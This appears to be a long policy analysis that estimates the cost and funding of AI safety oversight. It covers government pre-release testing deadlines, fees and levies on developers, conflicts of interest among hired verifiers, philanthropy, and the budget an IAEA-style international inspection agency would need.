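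The White House seems to have been part of the reason. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A month later, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its yearly funding, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That money can pay for more testers and better tests, but it can't secure access to a model that the White House wants to keep in the United States.

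A British law might not solve this either. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out making it compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If Britain required tests before release and the White House objected, an American company could delay its British launch.

Voluntary access can also be more dependable than it looks. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, though no statute required it to. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be approving access "customer by customer". American officials evidently have influence over American developers that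 British officials lack, though the White House has more of it than CAISSI.

Money can improve access indirectly by paying for good testers. Companies have some reason to cooperate with testers who find real flaws, because the companies can then fix those flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos model for safety testing in April, presumably in part because its testers are good. An overseer that developers shut out should still keep its testers, or it will have less to offer when it asks for access again.

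### Deadlines

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

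The government's head start is therefore at most 30 days, and a developer can offer a week or none at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if few models qualify or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations.

Outsiders can't measure the gaps. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but has kept it confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI did say it had submitted its Astra model.

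The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (a Democrat) and Mike Lawler (a Republican), would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the government didn't finish in time.

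OpenAI wants a similar rule for its proposed CAISI evaluations, though under its plan CAISI could only recommend changes and never block a release. If CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The rule is meant to keep an underfunded reviewer from holding up releases through no fault of the developer. This concern is serious because, without a deadline, Congress's failure to fund a few dozen civil servants could hold up releases from a company that spends $190 million a day.

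Khan objects that a pre-release review with a deadline constrains developers only as much as the agency's capacity allows. The busier the reviewers are, the more models developers release without a finished review, so a Congress that wanted weak oversight could get it by cutting the agency's budget without changing the law.

How much a deadline reduces coverage depends on how long a review takes and how closely releases are spaced. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released at least four models: Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Suppose one team of eight needs 42 days per model and receives four models on that schedule, one on day 0 and three on day 21.

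With a 30-day limit, the team finishes none of the reviews. It is 12 days short on the first model, and the deadline for the others, day 51, comes only nine days after the team could have started on them. With the full 60 days, the team finishes the first review on day 42 and the second on day 84, three days after that model's deadline, so one model is released with a finished review and three are released without one.

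The table shows the effect of adding staff, at IFP's yearly cost of about $456,000 per person. The last row assumes that twelve people can do in four weeks what eight do in six, which is optimistic because some tests can't start until others finish.

| Review staff | Yearly cost | Finished in 30 days | Finished in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of eight | $3.6 million | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Two teams of eight | $7.3 million | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
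| Four teams of eight | $14.6 million | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Four teams of twelve | $21.9 million | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Under the 30-day limit, quadrupling the number of teams doesn't help, because no team can finish a review in time. Under the 60-day limit, each extra team allows one more model to be reviewed on time. A yearly average would hide the problem, since one team can finish eight reviews a year if the models arrive evenly spaced. Four teams could finish more than thirty, so they could use quiet months to build tests.

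A longer deadline can substitute for staff. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. If the bill allowed another 30 days, the single team would finish two of the four models, the same gain as hiring a second team. Developers sometimes accept delays of this length. On November 30, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might delay it further (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But a company can end a delay it chose itself, and a general rule would also make its competitors wait.

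The team could also review every model less thoroughly, giving each of the four about 20 days within the 60-day limit. Some useful findings come quickly. UK AISI published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. A short review can show that a model is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially if the testers had no time to try different ways of drawing out its abilities.

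Borrowed staff might help with the NSA's reviews. Gottheimer says outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work, because the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, and a 30-day review leaves little time. The centers might be more useful if they ran some of the tests instead.

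### A test for which limit binds

An agency's records for the past year should show which limit is tightest. Someone judging its budget could ask for four things, in this order.

1. How many of the year's frontier models did the agency receive before release? If many are missing, access is the limit, and the agency needs legal powers or better relations with developers.
2. Did it finish reviewing the models it received before their developers released them? If it was late even when it had only one model to review, its reviews are too slow for the deadline and more teams won't help. If it was late only when several models arrived together, more teams will.
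3. Has it had posts open for months and salary money left over? If so, it is short of staff, and higher pay limits or better terms would do more than a larger appropriation.
4. If it received the models, finished on time and filled its posts, which developers did it still leave out for lack of funds? Only those are a clear case for more money.

UK AISI would not have enough access to Mythos 5.1, whatever its budget. CAISI probably has enough access to American models but not enough money, since its $10 million appropriation pays for only about 22 people at IFP's rates. With $84 million, it would more likely run short of staff than money.

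## Decide who pays

An agency that already has staff, access and time can use more money, which could come from taxpayers, the AI industry as a whole, donors or the developer under examination. A good source should provide enough money every year, give the payer no way to punish an unwelcome finding, and not steer examiners away from developers that need attention.

| Source | Size | Stability | Independence | Who gets examined |
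|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Could cover everything, but CAISI gets $10 million | Congress decides every year | No tie to developers, but exposed to politicians | Whoever Congress and the White House choose |
| Fees or levies on developers | Easily enough | Good once in law | Fairly good if payers can't choose their examiner | Mostly those who pay |
| Verifiers that developers hire | Grows with the number of developers | Good while the law requires them | Weak | Only companies above a threshold |
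| Philanthropy | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Depends on a few donors | No fees from developers, but donors may own AI shares | Whoever grants access |

### Appropriations

Taxpayers are the natural source of money for work that no company wants to buy, such as testing Chinese models or building tests from nuclear secrets. But the money often arrives late. On January 23, 114 days into fiscal 2026, President Trump signed the law that funded the Commerce Department and several other agencies for that year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). If CAISI had waited for that law before advertising new posts, and hiring had taken six months, the new staff would have worked for about two months of the fiscal year.

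Congress can reduce this uncertainty by appropriating several years of funding at once, as it did for chip factories in 2022, but that would not protect an agency from the president. For example, the White House removed CAISI's head and the administration halted CAISI's reports without changing its appropriation.

### How nuclear and drug regulators charge companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, apart from activities Congress excludes. It expects to collect $818.8 million in fees for fiscal 2026, or 84 percent of its $971.5 million budget. Companies pay $337 an hour for work on their own applications and inspections, which brings in $188.2 million. Annual fees bring in the other $630.6 million.

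This arrangement would suit AI oversight fairly well. Hourly fees could pay for examining each developer, and yearly fees for fixed costs such as building tests. The proportions are similar too, since hourly fees make up 23 percent of what the NRC collects and examinations make up about 21 percent of IFP's $84 million estimate for an equipped CAISI.

The NRC assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year directly on regulatory work, so a company pays about $499,000 for a full year of one person's time. IFP's estimate is about $480,000 per technical employee, excluding contracts and computing, which the NRC's rate also mostly excludes. At the NRC's rate, a developer would pay about $4 million a year for a team of eight. It would also pay for any hours the team lost because the developer was slow to hand over records.

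Fees can rise when a regulator's fixed costs are spread over fewer hours of work or fewer companies. The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer employees doing direct regulatory work, so each remaining hour had to cover more overhead. In AI, the problem would more likely be having too few companies to share the cost. If five developers split a fixed cost equally and one left the frontier, the other four would each pay 25 percent more.

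Fees don't free the NRC from politicians either. Congress still sets the budget, and the fees only recover it. An executive order of May 2025 called for fixed caps on the NRC's hourly charges, and the agency introduced them for some reviews in August 2026. Once a review reaches its cap, the company stops paying for further hours, so the agency has a reason to finish quickly even if it hasn't answered every question.

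The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug makers for reviews under a law passed in 1992. Companies pay when they apply to sell a new drug and then every year for drugs on the market, and the fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the review program. In return, the FDA commits to review deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the law every five years. The law also stops the FDA from collecting the fees if Congress cuts its funding for the program below a set floor. An AI levy should have a similar floor, or Congress could use the levy to replace existing funding.

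FDA drug reviews became much faster after 1992, but researchers disagree about the effect on safety. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the result. If Carpenter's team was right, the harm came from the deadlines agreed as part of the fee deal, not from reviewers trying to please the companies that paid them. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model when CAISI runs out of time would create a similar pressure, with or without fees.

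Drug makers accept the fees partly because they can't sell a drug without approval. AI developers don't need approval, so if CAISI charged for each model it tested, a developer could avoid the fee by refusing the test. A fee for AI oversight therefore has to apply to every company above a threshold, whether or not it agrees to testing.

### The EU's charge on large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines for supervising them. In 2024 it charged platforms with more than 45 million monthly users a total of €58.2 million, meant to cover its costs in 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

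The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of the fee-funded work at €42.56 million, about €15.6 million less than the Commission charged in fees, partly because it hired 80 people later in the year than planned. About 138 full-time staff supervised 24 services, or nearly six for each service. Half of the money went on staff and the rest on contracts, IT systems and outside experts, whereas IFP set aside 15 percent of its AI budget for contracts and computing.

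Much less of this budget goes to overseeing smaller platforms. The general EU budget paid for another €3.57 million of work under the law, including help with enforcement against platforms below the threshold. Fees covered 92 percent of the total, including all of the work on the largest companies. An AI overseer funded this way could have a well-staffed team for OpenAI and nobody assigned to a small maker of open-weight models.

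The Commission divides the charge in proportion to each service's users in the EU. No provider has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

Both rules would work badly for AI developers. A company that publishes its weights doesn't know how many people use them, and a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users. The cap is worse, because a company that made a net loss for the year would pay nothing. That could include Anthropic, whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about $1.3 billion less than its operating expenses.

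Companies can also challenge a fee in court. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) held that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, but it did not reject the idea of a supervisory fee. Lawmakers who want a reliable AI levy should therefore write the formula into the law itself.

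### New York's charge

New York will start charging AI developers in January 2027. Under the version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, developers above a revenue threshold pay the full running costs of the office that enforces the act. Earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and neither does California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

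The act doesn't set the amount of the charge. Each company will pay a "pro rata" share, but the act doesn't specify whether shares are equal or based on revenue. In the autumn of 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment. If the office grew to ten people at IFP's rate of $456,000 each, it would cost about $4.6 million a year, or about $900,000 for each of five companies paying equally.

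A company that doesn't pay its share cannot legally develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This ban is a much stronger threat than the act's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. Anthropic spends enough in less than five minutes to cover a year of those fines.

Developers won't necessarily pay for testing in New York. The governor also launched a center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the center has $55 million in donations and capital. Spread over five years, that would be about $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's appropriation.

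If the federal FRONTIER Act overrode New York's rules on transparency and incident reports, as Rep. Trahan's office intends, New York's office might have little left to do, and the state would have few costs to recover.

### Verifiers that developers hire

The FRONTIER Act would put most of the cost of close examination directly on developers, because each very large developer would choose and pay its own licensed verifier.

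A verifier has a conflict of interest when the developer it checks pays its fee. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $5.34 million a year, the price of deep oversight estimated earlier, and the verifier finds a serious weakness just before a launch. If the verifier reports the weakness, the developer can hire another verifier next year. The risk of losing the contract gives the verifier a reason to soften its report, even if the developer never asks it to.

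King thinks competition will improve verifiers, since no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. King is probably right about speed. But a very large developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so it would hardly matter to it whether a verifier charges $4 million or $5 million. It would benefit far more from a verifier that rarely objects to a launch, so verifiers might compete on leniency instead.

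The bill has several safeguards against this. The verifier must send its report to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over a draft that it alone has seen. The under secretary can also order another assessment to check the findings. Verifiers have a good reason to report problems, because a verifier loses its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

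The bill's rules for verifiers also have gaps. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives bars a developer from tying its yearly compliance auditor's pay to the auditor's findings, and bars the two from having a financial interest in each other. The section on verifiers contains neither rule, though verifiers have much more influence. It also sets no minimum contract length and doesn't require a developer to explain why it replaced a verifier. The under secretary would have to fill these gaps through conflict-of-interest regulations, which are due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

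The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess. People could sue only over a death or serious injury that resulted from a verifier's willful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but the protection leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for leniency.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to make developers avoid lenient verifiers. Developers that pass a private regulator's checks would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but if the government revoked the regulator's license, every developer it covers would lose that protection. A careful company would then have a reason not to share a regulator with a careless one. This threat isn't available under the FRONTIER Act, which protects verifiers,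 not developers, from lawsuits. If only two or three regulators held licenses under Ball's plan, however, officials might hesitate to revoke one and expose several companies to lawsuits at once.

Another common protection is to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often worry when a single client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but that frontier AI may have too few companies for such limits. Five developers are almost certain to be in the top tier. A verifier that worked for all five and had no other clients would get 20 percent of its income from each if they paid equally. To stay under 15 percent, it would need at least seven equal clients, and a second verifier would need another seven. Verifiers would have to do other work, such as testing for banks, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

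### Assigned verifiers and pooled funds

The conflict of interest would be much smaller if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator chose their verifiers. Five developers paying $5.34 million each would contribute $26.7 million a year, the same amount they would otherwise pay verifiers directly. The regulator could rotate the verifiers, for example every three years.

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory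 met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. Smoke is also easier to recheck than AI safeguards. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent verifiers might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and nobody could prove either wrong. A regulator with only two or three verifiers to choose from also couldn't rotate them much.

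Brundage and colleagues discuss other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-risk industries. They see a particular advantage in insurers, which lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has no financial interest in preventing losses beyond its policy limit. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage. An insurer that had promised to pay at most $200 million would have the same financial interest in preventing a $1 billion accident as a $50 billion one. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment method yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They want progress on a payment method by the end of 2026.

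### What the FRONTIER Act leaves unfunded

Private verifiers wouldn't remove the need for public money. Critics of the FRONTIER Act point out that it creates the office of the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no authorized budget and no special power to hire experts at higher pay. The draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI both. The FRONTIER Act's only fee covers the cost of registering large developers.

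In its first 180 days, the office would have to write minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a model or framework has changed enough to trigger new duties. After that, it would have to review every incident report and at least two verifier reports a year for each very large developer. It would also receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, normally every three months, so ten large developers would send forty a year.

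A staff of 30, with 20 supervising the verifiers and ten writing rules, reading reports and running the register, would cost about $13.7 million a year at IFP's rates. If two of them worked on registration, fees would cover about $900,000. The remaining $12.8 million is more than CAISI's whole appropriation, and Congress would have to find another source for it.

If Congress didn't give the office enough money to process license applications, verification might never begin. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no verifier were licensed, their duty to hire one would be postponed indefinitely without any change in the law.

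King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could give verifiers shared methods for measuring what models can do. Without shared methods, each verifier might build its own tests. If three verifiers each built a network like UK AISI's Zero Energy, they would spend a total of about $2.6 million on staff, compared with $875,000 for one shared network.

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would not require evaluators to be licensed. This would save most of the cost of supervising them, but it would also remove the penalty that the FRONTIER Act relies on most, the loss of a license. Developers could still choose strict evaluators to protect their reputations, but careless developers would be the least likely to do so.

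### Philanthropy

Donors recently committed $71 million to METR in six months, seven times what Congress appropriates to CAISI in a year. But commitments can cover several years, and a few donors can change their minds much faster than a legislature can repeal a levy. Donations are useful for trying out new methods, such as METR's work inside Anthropic, but they are a poor way to fund a yearly duty.

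METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes the direct conflict of interest, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from them, which leaves a subtler one. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid awkward findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see its next model. The credits can also be worth a lot, like the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by using donations to buy computing where a developer sells access.

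Some donors may also have a stake in the companies. Anthropic alone spent $2.1 billion on a charitable donation program in the first nine months of 2026, and many people who care about AI safety have become rich from AI shares. If these donors funded an evaluator, they could lose a lot from a harsh report on their own company. Evaluators could publish large donors' holdings in AI companies, as auditors already disclose their own.

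A government agency can take donations through a foundation. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health both have one, and members of Congress have proposed another for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. A NIST foundation could pay for guest researchers or equipment without waiting for an appropriation. But the obvious donors would be large technology companies, and a gift for one kind of test could draw staff away from other tests. The foundation should refuse money from frontier developers for any work that examines them, or at least stop them from choosing how CAISI uses it.

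### A levy that raises $84 million

If Congress had the five largest developers split the $84 million cost of IFP's center equally, each would pay $16.8 million. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year, so its share would be at most about 1 percent of its annual revenue.

For the companies likely to pay, it would be far less than that. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 corresponds to about $44 billion a year. The other figures in the table are round numbers for 2025, and the one for xAI is a rough assumption that includes its affiliates.

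| Developer | Yearly revenue | An equal share of $16.8 million, as a percentage of revenue | Share if divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $400 billion | 0.004% | $49.6 million |
| Meta | $200 billion | 0.008% | $24.8 million |
| Anthropic | $44 billion | 0.04% | $5.5 million |
| xAI, with SpaceX and X | $20 billion | 0.08% | $2.5 million |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | 0.13% | $1.6 million |
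| Total | $677 billion | 0.012% | $84 million |

OpenAI's revenue has very likely grown since 2025, in which case the table overstates its burden. Even if every figure were off by a factor of two, the five companies could easily afford the levy.

Dividing the cost is harder. Equal shares are simple but burden the company with the least revenue most. Dividing by revenue would make Google and Meta pay 89 percent, mostly because of their advertising revenue, while OpenAI would pay less than 2 percent. The EU's cap of 0.05 percent of profit would shift even more of the cost to Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned roughly $130 billion in profit in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, so the cap would allow charges of up to about $65 million and $30 million. If the other three companies made losses, Google and Meta would have to cover the whole cost.

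AI development spending seems a fairer basis for the levy because it tracks the activity that creates work for examiners. The FRONTIER Act's regulator would need spending figures anyway to assign companies to tiers. Each of the five must have spent at least $10 billion over three years, so the levy would take at most 0.5 percent of their combined AI spending. Companies would have only a small incentive to understate their spending, because at that rate hiding $1 billion would save at most $5 million.

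The law should also let the agency spend the levy on developers that don't pay it. Otherwise the levy would have the same bias as the EU's charge, and the agency would still need an appropriation to test Chinese open-weight models or examine a startup. Screening 30 releases a year from smaller developers would cost about $2.4 million, which would add only $480,000 to each of the five companies' bills.

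## Estimate what an international body would cost

A levy lets one government examine the developers within its reach, but it doesn't let American examiners read DeepSeek's safety records or Chinese examiners read OpenAI's. That limit is the main reason for wanting an international body. No such body exists, so any estimate of its cost has to start from what other organizations spend.

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organizations, sorts them into six groups by what they do, and estimates what an AI organization in each group would cost.

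| Function | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the ranges mainly distinguish a body that writes reports from one that runs laboratories. Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change costs only about $10 million a year because it depends on volunteer scientists, and it publishes its main reports every five to seven years. An AI panel would have to publish much more often and would probably have to pay its experts. Paying 50 experts for three months' work a year, at an annual rate of $350,000, would cost $4.4 million,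 nearly half the climate panel's budget.

The range for joint research looks too low for a body that wants to build frontier models. Anthropic spent an average of about $2.1 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, $10 billion would last less than five months. Curl doubts that governments could match the companies, but notes that research on AI risks alone would be cheaper, since testing existing models takes far less computing power than training new ones.

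Curl also suggests that a body enforcing standards could charge for audits. If 45 companies each paid $200,000 a year, it would collect $9 million, which he rounds up to $10 million. That fee is lower than the $235,000 estimated earlier for a year of light oversight. Only ten to fifteen developers are at the frontier, and fifteen would pay a total of $3 million a year.

### What nuclear inspections cost

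The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million (about $508 million at $1.15 to the euro), of which €171.4 million ($197 million) is for verification. The rest goes to work such as nuclear safety, cancer care and administration, so using the whole budget would overstate the cost of verification by a factor of more than 2.5.

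The agency plans another €40.2 million of verification work that its regular budget doesn't cover and that depends on voluntary contributions.

| Verification work in 2026 | Regular budget | Needs voluntary money |
|---|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions | €68.6 million | €1.4 million |
| Cameras, seals and other instruments | €25.0 million | €8.7 million |
| Computing and information security | €18.2 million | €7.8 million |
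| Analysis of information, including satellite images | €14.4 million | €5.2 million |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | €12.6 million | €3.4 million |
| Management, planning, training and other work | €32.6 million | €13.6 million |
| Total (rounded) | €171.4 million | €40.2 million |

The IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verifications in 2024, at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. Dividing the regular budget by 1,380 gives about €124,000 ($143,000) per facility, or €153,000 ($176,000) if donors paid for everything on the list. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, according to the IAEA, or about ten days per facility.

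A day of inspection in the field costs far more than the inspector's salary and hotel bill. In 2022, the IAEA had 858 safeguards staff, €152 million from its regular budget and €26 million from other sources. Its inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field, which works out to about €12,700 a day. The agency has a core group of just over 275 inspectors, so most of the safeguards staff probably analyze data, maintain equipment and plan visits.

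Equipment reduces the number of visits. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If a seal is intact and the camera recording is complete, an inspector doesn't have to measure everything in the room again.

Spending per country varies widely around this average. The 2026 budget has €10.5 million for verification in Iran, about 15 percent of the money for the three inspection divisions. The remaining €58.2 million covers roughly 190 other countries with safeguards agreements, or about €306,000 each. Iran gets more partly because most of those countries have little nuclear material, but also because suspicion makes inspections more expensive. An AI agency would probably spend much of its money on one or two countries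 that others distrust.

### What would be cheaper or dearer for AI

An AI agency would have far fewer sites to visit if it covered only the largest data centers. It wouldn't need a laboratory for radioactive samples, and it could do some checks remotely. One proposal is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and see whether they return a solution in time. A chip that doesn't may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. These checks are still proposals, though, and the agency would save money only after they had been developed, which would add to costs at first.

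An AI agency's staff would be more expensive than the IAEA's. The IAEA's 2022 figures come to about €207,000 ($239,000) per employee, including equipment and all other costs, whereas IFP allowed about $456,000 per employee for an American center. The work is also harder to standardize, because there is no agreed quantity of computation that makes a model dangerous, while inspectors can weigh uranium and physicists broadly agree on how much of it makes a bomb. An AI agency would therefore need people to build tests as well as inspectors.

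The product is also easier to hide, because someone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks and run them in an ordinary data center. Inspecting the largest sites would therefore catch a forbidden training run more reliably than later use of the model. Inspectors would also see trade secrets worth billions of dollars, which would raise security costs and make companies reluctant to allow inspections.

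Planning for inspections while a nuclear facility is being designed reduces the risk of expensive changes later, according to World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, an article about safeguards and the nuclear industry. The same is probably true of data centers. Recording which chips are installed and leaving space for an inspector's equipment should cost little during construction, but doing so in a finished building full of running chips could interrupt its customers' work.

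### Whom an international agency would inspect

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then harmonize their rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's rules. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint project with companies.

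Under this plan, the agency would concentrate on five to ten very large companies and their chip clusters. Belfield argues that these are easier to watch than the nuclear industry because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with six to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. But he assumes that progress will keep depending on ever-larger training runs. If companies can improve models in other ways, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5, a body that watches only the largest runs would miss some of the most capable models.

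The agency would begin with cheap checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspect data centers later. The IAEA also started small, with guidelines in the late 1950s and early 1960s that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

Robert Trager and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023 for an International AI Organisation, which would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Civil aviation and shipping work similarly, with an international body setting standards and national regulators doing most of the checking. Certifying countries would be cheaper for the international body but not for the world, because each country would still need its own examiners. It would also rely on governments to report honestly on companies they may regard as national champions.

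Other proposals would cover much more. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. It would also require countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Thousands of universities and companies could own a cluster of that size.

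### How the threshold changes the number of sites

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours if the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,500 chips. If the threshold were ten times lower, a run at the threshold would need a tenth as many chips, and many more sites have that many.

No public list covers every large data center, so the number of sites in the table is a guess. It assumes that the largest site has the equivalent of a million H100 chips, the second-largest half as many, the third a third as many, and so on, which is roughly how the sizes of cities vary. The real distribution could be quite different.

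The estimate assumes 30 days of inspection a year at each site, three times the IAEA's average. A day of inspection costs about $5,500, based on the cost of the IAEA's inspection divisions divided by their days in the field. Inspection therefore costs $165,000 per site, and monitoring equipment adds $35,000, for a total of $200,000.

The total also includes about $143 million that doesn't change with the number of sites. Of this, $90 million is for headquarters, analysis and building tests, estimated as what remains of the IAEA's regular verification budget after inspections and instruments. The other $53 million pays for deep oversight of ten developers at $5.34 million each.

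| Threshold (operations) | Chips for a 90-day run | Sites | Site inspections | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 3 | $0.6 million | $144 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 30 | $6 million | $149 million |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 300 | $60 million | $203 million |
| 10^24 | 325 | 3,000 | $600 million | $743 million |

Above 10^26 operations, the threshold hardly affects the cost, because nearly all the money goes to headquarters and the company teams. Below 10^25, site inspections account for most of the cost. An agency with a threshold of 10^24 would cost several times as much as the IAEA's whole verification program, and even that estimate is too low, because the agency would cover more than ten developers. If inspectors visited every cluster above 16 chips, the same pattern would give about 62,500 sites and a cost of $12.5 billion a year. The draft treaty deals with this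 by having countries move their chips into a smaller number of monitored facilities.

Higher pay could also raise the total. IFP's cost per person is about 1.9 times the IAEA's. If everything except the company teams cost 1.9 times as much, the agency with a 10^26 threshold would need about $235 million a year instead of $149 million. Both figures are in the middle of Curl's range for enforcing standards.

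A developer could also train more slowly to avoid detection. Over a full year, a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 8,000 chips, and about 125 sites would have that many. Covering them all would add $19 million to the $149 million. A run split between several smaller sites would be harder to detect, and inspecting each site on its own might not reveal it.

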